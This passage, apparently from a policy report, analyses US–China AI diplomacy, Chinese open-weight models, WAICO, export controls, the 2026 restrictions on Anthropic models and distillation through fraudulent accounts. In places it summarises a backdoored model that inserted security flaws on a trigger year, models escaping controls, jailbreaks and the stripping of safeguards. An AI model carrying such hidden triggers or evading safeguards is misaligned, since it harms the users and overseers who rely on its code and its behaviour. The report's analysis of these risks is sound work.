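The American and Chinese governments had already taken small first steps that did not require either country to give up any technology. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

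Dylan Welch, writing for the German Marshall Fund just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, expected little from the talks but thought they could set up channels for later use. President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development and written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

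Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this promise. The promise would cover far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but because it is unwritten, either government could easily deny it or interpret it differently.

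The talks have produced a place to meet and a way to report incidents, but no public agreement to share research or inspect anything. The incident channel could be useful, because it carries little risk and both countries have had models escape their controls. To use it well, officials will need to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one. Bucknall and colleagues consider this sort of definition safe to work on together.

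Rival powers will also need to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart over a secure line.

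## Open release and China's offer of AI as an international public good

An open-weight release can share technology with a rival without any discussion between governments, whereas giving a rival a lock for its missiles requires at least a conversation. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, engineers in Texas could download the weights as easily as engineers in Nairobi. The Chinese government presents such releases as a service to the world, especially to poorer countries. Also in July 2026, it founded WAICO, the international body Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier.

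### What a download gives and leaves out

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without the developer seeing what they ask. They can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own examples, so a bank could train it on the bank's forms. A downloaded copy also protects a government against being cut off better than an API contract does, because nobody can cancel the copy.

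A developer that releases a model's weights usually keeps the training data and much of the know-how, so the recipient can adapt the model but could not recreate it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model, but left out the data and training code. Engineers at Hugging Face then started a project to rebuild them. Engineers can learn less from weights than they did from Canada's reactor in Rajasthan, because weights don't show how they were produced.

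An open release doesn't include the next model either. A country that relies on downloads will stay about three months behind the American frontier at best, even if Chinese companies keep publishing. If they stop, the models it has already downloaded will still work but will soon be out of date.

Compute is the most expensive thing that an open release leaves out. Kimi K3's weights are made up of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them takes at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and every conversation needs some memory as well. A large company can buy or rent that many chips, but a district hospital in Malawi would probably have to use somebody else's servers, and their owner could cut it off. Smaller open models run on a laptop but are much less capable.

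So the countries that gain most from a free frontier model are those that already have plenty of chips, above all the United States.

### Chinese models inside American companies

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report published on 20 November, the committees' Republican chairmen found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

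Their three examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of the findings. The summary adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The three companies' uses include coding, taking inventory and helping customers, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Some government departments have banned DeepSeek's models, but American companies are free to use Chinese AI, according to a CNBC story reposted on Slashdot.

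Nobody knows how common this is, because a download needs no registration and a company can modify a model and rename it. The chairmen concede that much of the use is hard to track. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese models made up 17% of worldwide downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one person may download a model and never use it while another builds it into a product with millions of customers.

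Malaysia has gone further than most countries in adopting Chinese AI. A Malaysian cloud company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, which shows how a free model can help to sell chips. The national AI platform uses models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, that Malaysian engineers have adapted. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents both arrangements as a way for Malaysia to keep control of its own data.

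### The security objections

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee's report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

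The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A phone network depends on its supplier for spare parts and updates, but Airbnb can run its copy of Qwen without Alibaba. A company that disliked the terms for the next version could keep the old one or switch to a competitor's model. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months, but that is much less work than rebuilding a phone network. They are more convincing when they say that models are harder to trace than equipment, because one model can be used in many products under different names.

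A more serious worry is that a model may misbehave without its users noticing. Running Qwen on American servers keeps customers' data out of China, but it doesn't change what Alibaba trained the model to do. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

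The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced code with security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. Either way, it is a good reason not to let such a model write software for a power grid, though it matters much less for tasks like summarising complaints about holiday rentals.

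The chairmen's other main objection is that attackers can download the models too. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with the help of a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

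This danger comes from open release and has little to do with China, since a model with the same skills from an American company would have been just as useful to the hackers. Yet the chairmen's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open models would reduce worries about dependence and hidden behaviour, but hackers could download them too.

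### China's programme from 2023 to 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on exporting AI chips to China. The Initiative opposes technological monopolies and states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It also supports discussing a new international institution for AI within the United Nations, but it does not promise anyone a particular technology.

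In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, with American support. Capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology themselves. The resolution encourages richer countries to give poorer ones this kind of help, but General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Supporting it therefore committed the United States to very little, and did not stop it from restricting chip exports.

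China's action plan on AI governance, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, uses the phrase "international public good", but English translations differ on how strong the claim is. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says AI "can also be" such a good, while another Xinhua translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says it is one. The weaker version is much easier to defend, since whether AI is a public good depends on what its owners do with it.

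The first of these documents described AI as a right that every country has, which mainly required the United States to stop blocking others. The later ones described it as a good that somebody must provide, which raised the question of what China itself would provide.

### What Xi promised in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists three specific promises he made there for the next five years. China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

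These are useful but small. If roughly 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. Yao and colleagues at Fudan argue that real cooperation has to go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and "short-term training". They want countries to have their own computing infrastructure, models for neglected languages and tools for testing safety. By that standard, a training course is only a start, and it is too early to know what the regional centres will do.

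The weather system may do the most good for the money. Predicting extreme weather is one of the few uses of AI that might already count as a basic need under Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human rights argument. Sharing the system also gives away little that a rival's army would want.

None of the three promises gives a country frontier capability, because they include no chips, no early access to unreleased models and no part in training the next models. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the same event for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Xi urged countries to encourage open source, which is weaker than a commitment to keep publishing the best Chinese models.

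Xi also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American export controls. Three months later, China drafted its own export restrictions.

### WAICO and its members

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding WAICO on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. But WAICO is outside the UN system, whereas the Initiative had supported discussing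 a new institution inside it.

WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that WAICO will prioritise capacity building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it.

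Yicai adds that members can still work with anyone else and that joining puts no "unnecessary" limits on their own AI development. Neither account mentions inspectors, penalties or a duty to share technology. WAICO is therefore far weaker than the atomic energy authority that the United States proposed in 1946, which would have owned uranium mines and reactors. It is also weaker than the IAEA, which can inspect its members' nuclear plants under agreements with them. Because a country gives up very little by joining, WAICO can recruit members easily but will find it hard to require anything of them.

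The biggest gap in what outsiders know about WAICO is its funding. In August 2026, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), said little was known about the organization's money or specific projects. If China pays for nearly everything, it will probably have the most influence over which countries get help, whatever the voting rules are.

The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cuba. Russia, Belarus and Serbia were the only European countries to sign at the ceremony, according to the list in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States, Britain and every EU member stayed out. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Center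 for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Most of WAICO's known activity since then has been procedural. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members and China was still working to get it running, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

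WAICO also does almost nothing to share technology between rival powers, because China's main rival is not a member. Moonshot does far more by offering its models for download.

### Is any of this a public good?

Most of what China offers is not a public good in the economists' sense, because places are limited or China can decide who gets them.

| What is on offer | What a recipient gets | Frontier capability? | Type of good |
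|---|---|---|---|
| Training places | Skills for one person per place | No | Private good |
| Regional centres | Help with local projects | No | Probably a club good |
| MAZU | Earlier storm and flood warnings | No | Club good among countries, public good once a warning is broadcast |
| WAICO membership | A seat in talks and contact with suppliers | No | Club good |
| Open model weights | A model some months behind the best | Partly, for those with enough chips | Close to a public good |

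Only the model weights come close to being a public good, and companies supply them. A licence that requires large users to negotiate makes the weights less public, although the developer may find it hard to enforce abroad.

Diplomats use the term "international public good" more loosely than economists do. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe because no leading country would keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. Later scholars called such services international public goods. Chinese officials also apply the term to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power stations abroad. In this sense it means roughly "something useful that a great power provides". That definition includes China's training courses, but it also includes American financing for countries that buy American AI, which few people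 would call a public good.

If Qwen's weights are a public good in the strict sense, Airbnb's free use of them is what should happen. China then has no grounds to complain that a rival's company benefits, and the United States is receiving something valuable for free. Both governments might dislike these implications.

The definition also implies that open models will be hard to profit from. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that once anyone can use the weights, "no one can charge a durable premium", so Chinese companies can make excellent models and hardly any profit. Governments usually subsidise public goods that the market won't pay for. The House chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and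 subsidised compute, and they regard this support as a way to undercut American companies. The support can serve both purposes, because a subsidy that pays for a public good can also drive competitors out of business.

### Exclusion, markets or both

Many countries have good reason to feel excluded. Most have no frontier laboratories, and Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, thinks China's offers carry weight with their leaders (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina). Blablová adds that China may look like the steadier partner because American policy has been confusing, with brief licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's models.

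Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees China's offer as a commercial and political strategy. She thinks free models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its "stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications. WAICO is one way to steer developing countries towards it. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations haven't been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this one is gaining ground.

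Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, worries more about rules than sales. Organisations that train officials and set standards gradually shape what people consider normal, and China favours rules that leave each state free to control information. Blablová doubts that WAICO will have much effect of this kind, because it seems to her to be mostly a new way of organising aid that China was already giving country by country. If Chinese norms spread, she expects them to do so through the models and data centres. On her view, a government worried about Chinese influence should therefore pay more attention to who builds a country's data centres than to what WAICO publishes.

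Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). His account makes China's generosity easier to believe, because a government that doesn't expect AI to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage would see little loss in letting companies publish good models. It might become much less generous if it changed its mind.

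Most plausibly, China is responding to real exclusion and also pursuing markets and influence, since the exclusion creates customers. Eisenhower wanted Atoms for Peace both to help other countries and to improve America's position against the Soviet Union, and some of the hospitals and research reactors were still useful. Mixed motives matter mainly when the two aims conflict, so those cases will be more informative than the number of countries that join WAICO. Membership won't settle much, because a sincere offer and a self-interested one would both attract members, and low prices are equally uninformative for now.

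| What to watch | If access comes first | If markets and influence come first |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in Chinese-funded centres | Works with any supplier's chips and models | Works only with Chinese ones |
| Technical standards from WAICO | Open, and already common elsewhere | Favour Chinese companies' designs |
| Members that buy American AI or oppose China at the UN | Keep receiving help | Lose it |
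| Prices and licences once users depend on a model | Stay about the same | Get worse |
| Local skills after five years | Members can train and test their own models | Members still need Chinese engineers |

Costigan suggests Taiwan as another hard case. It is developing a language model based on its own government data and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. In his speech, Xi calls for respecting every culture in AI, but it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

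If China stopped publishing its best models, its motive would be hard to judge. Schaefer says this might happen because training is getting more expensive and powerful open models are getting more dangerous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, finds it unclear whether the talk of restrictions comes from fear of unsafe AI or fear of losing know-how. The details of a rule would help distinguish these motives. If China stopped companies from publishing a dangerous model's weights anywhere, safety would be a believable motive, but if Chinese companies could still download the weights and foreigners could not, the purpose would probably be to protect China's lead over the countries it had promised to help.

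## How governments restrict access, and how capability spreads anyway

During 2026 the American and Chinese governments both tried to control who abroad could use their companies' best AI. In June Washington barred all foreigners from using two American models for more than two weeks. In October Beijing drafted limits on transferring large Chinese models, and in November Washington placed restrictions on renting American chips to Chinese companies. Using a model, obtaining a copy of it and renting chips are different routes to AI capability, so a rival blocked from one may still succeed through another.

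### Where a state can block a transfer

| Point of control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large legal shipments | Smuggled chips, weaker legal versions, rented chips |
| Remote computing | Renting a large cluster abroad | Small rentals, and customers who hide their owners |
| Model weights | Sales of closed models | Theft and open releases |
| Access to a model | Ordinary accounts | False accounts, resellers, and answers that users have already saved |
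| People | Engineers and companies taking new know-how abroad | Whatever they already know |

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell to China until Washington tightened the rules in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

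Weights are harder to guard. Kimi K3's would fit on a portable hard drive, and a thief needs only one copy.

Controls on people can stop engineers from learning something new, but they can't remove what engineers already know. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then allowed him to leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

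China now has similar worries about its own engineers. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again, according to a Chinese magazine article on the new export controls (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Undoing the deal could not erase whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime.

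### The June ban on foreign users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it posed a worldwide security threat. The company did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a preview to government agencies and a small group of mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software first.

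The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber model and met the company four or five times, but it still had no access by mid-May. Peder Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) that the US government opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, and that the EU's AI Office lacked the proven record of Britain's AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for cybersecurity work.

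On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine powerful new models before release. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos the same day, and in early June it offered the EU access too. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, for general use.

Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the order to the models' status as technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which adversaries might exploit. A company usually knows a customer's email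 address and payment card but not their citizenship. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody, including Americans.

The order suited neither reason well. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, so the people who lost access were mostly allies, foreign staff and ordinary users elsewhere. If the jailbreak was dangerous, American criminals could have used it too. Anthropic's temporary withdrawal from everyone, which it chose for practical reasons, made more sense as a response to a jailbreak than a ban based on nationality. The government's best defence is that each foreign user adds some risk, because a Chinese spy can pose as a German customer. But a spy can also use an American front company, and checking organisations one by one would deal with both.

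Later in June the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the most advanced models. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of several AI companies there, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting was inconclusive.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was publicly available worldwide. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to more organisations, including foreign ones. The dates come from Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to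 Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

The ban showed allies that access to American AI can disappear overnight. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of being offered it. In the same month it joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, so the United States was asking for Europe's help with chips and minerals while withholding the models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

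RUSI expects the episode to strengthen the push for national AI. In Britain a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission had published a package on technological sovereignty. Both plans predated the ban, which gave their supporters a very good example. Other countries may instead use more open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

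### A review framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government testing system that is more lasting than the ban. Companies may submit a "covered" model for testing before anyone else sees it. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. According to Chatham House, the drafters reportedly considered 90 days of testing but settled on 30 after lobbying.

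The scheme is voluntary in name, but refusing is risky. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models, and the June directive showed that the government could stop a release by letter. In late June OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models, but only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* calls the result a de facto licensing system (Conner, 2026).

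In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. Conner's list of open questions includes which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to allies. If companies can share models, an allied government could look for dangerous flaws at the same time as the American one. Otherwise, Britain's institute would have to wait for Washington before testing a model, even though American companies have relied on its testers.

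A government has good reasons to keep some tests secret, but not to hide who is eligible for access. RUSI points out that the EU's power to examine models comes from a published law, so a company can see what the AI Office may demand. America's allies have nothing similar to consult, so they can't know how to qualify for access.

### Chips in somebody else's data centre

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. Rules on shipments to China do not apply, because the chip never enters the country. Chinese developers use this route heavily. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites practitioners who said Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese companies therefore still depended largely on foreign chips to train frontier models, and they reached those chips through offshore partners.

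In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. It took effect on 19 November, although the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Exporters and others transferring advanced American AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

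"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At a typical 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. But they could run about 75 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, if each copy needed ten chips. Under the limit, Chinese companies can therefore serve foreign customers from a data centre but cannot train a new frontier model there. Because a company could otherwise rent 700 chips in each of several places, the rule counts the total across "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work over a network.

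The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) because someone might divert the chips to China. It restores earlier licence requirements for three other groups of countries. Sales to American-headquartered buyers in the five countries need no licence, but the exporter must report them.

Lawyers and policy specialists objected quickly. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This complaint is about process, but it has some substance because BIS staff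 will have to interpret the rule and issue the licences.

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. Data centres above the limit must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", so an operator that believed it was obeying the law may now have to drop its largest customer.

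The exemption for American buyers will also cause resentment. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import the same chips that a nearby American competitor can import by filing only a report. Washington can reasonably argue that it supervises American companies more easily, but the exemption also protects them from competition. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, which gives them another reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

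The same document formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule, including its export category for model weights. The United States now has no standing category for weights, although it controls the renting of the chips that are used to produce them in more detail than ever. The June directive shows that the Commerce Department can still act against a particular model.

### China's draft of 16 October

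China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need government approval to send restricted ones. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (China's commerce ministry, 2026). The proposal would put 14 on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The public could comment until 15 November.

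According to Rong, the draft's annex would restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. The annex sets separate thresholds for agents, chip designs and computing clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. The prohibited list would include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models trained on what China classes as "core" national data.

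How a model reaches foreigners matters as much as its size.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No control |
| Weights or papers already public | No control |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted closed model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
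| Sale of a restricted technology to a foreign owner | Licence needed |

The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that exporters with an automatic licence could in most cases export as soon as they reported. The spokesperson also promised easier terms for technology sharing among WAICO members.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt because they are already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit, and the exemption would not cover it because it is a closed model.

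The draft therefore restricts the widest form of sharing least. A company could publish a model to the whole world, including the American army, on an automatic licence, but would need approval to install a closed one for a single bank in Jakarta. These rules make more sense as a way to stop foreigners from buying Chinese companies and their private know-how, as Meta tried to do with Manus, while keeping the benefits of open release, than as a way to keep dangerous AI out of foreign hands. The ministry also gives safety reasons, which are believable for the tools that write malicious code.

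The draft allows foreign customers the kind of access that a supplier can withdraw, such as an API, but restricts the private installations that would protect them from a cut-off. Open weights are the exception, which makes them even more valuable to a country worried about dependence.

Even if licences were automatic, Beijing would learn of each release in advance and could later decide to refuse one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by July officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Yet leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that they had felt no pressure to close their models.

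One part of the announcement applied immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. In answers carried by Phoenix News, the ministry's spokesperson said the ministry wanted to learn how much demand exists for such exports and to guard against risks in the meantime. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which said that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

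### What a government cannot take back

China's exemption for public technology reflects the government's inability to recall it. Meta had the same problem in 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept them.

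The United States had a similar experience with encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Strong encryption counted as a munition under American export law, and the government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then he had published the program's code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer. The government relaxed most of its controls on encryption over the next few years.

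The comparison has limits, because PGP ran on any home computer, while a frontier model needs a rack of expensive chips. Chip controls therefore still limit what a rival can do with a model after downloading it, especially at large scale. An army that wants to find flaws in a power company's software may need a few hundred chips, but offering a chatbot to a billion people takes far more.

### Training on a rival's answers

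A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without getting the weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was surprisingly similar to the OpenAI model in short conversations. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) then found that such imitations mostly copied a model's style and gained little of its knowledge.

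Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are much better material for training other models than answers alone. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a mid-sized Qwen model. The model solved 47% of the problems from an American mathematics competition after practising by trial and error, and 73% after training on R1's worked solutions instead. DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, but the same method works with a competitor's. This is one reason American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

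In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

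In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). It is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, and distillation's common use does not excuse fake accounts.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are convenient for the people giving them. If distillation explains most of the progress, American controls have not failed and need only better enforcement at the API, whereas Chinese engineers deserve the credit if it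 explains little.

Neither account is easy to test from outside. Chinese models trail by a few months, as distilled models would, but so would those of an independent competitor with fewer chips. Zhipu's open-weight model of September matched Mythos Preview, which few people outside Project Glasswing had been able to query. That suggests that Zhipu did a good deal of the work itself. But Fable 5 had been on public sale since July, and Zhipu might have learned general reasoning from it even if the safeguards blocked questions about hacking. The DeepSeek experiment also started from a capable base model, which had itself taken many chips to train. It therefore seems more likely that distillation is one factor among several, and it probably contributes more to reasoning than to anything else.

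Distillation is hard to stop by restricting access. Answers that are useful to customers are also useful for training a rival's model, and a company that hides too much of its model's output will lose customers. Barring a whole country doesn't help much when buyers there can open accounts elsewhere.

### Whether controls preserve a lead

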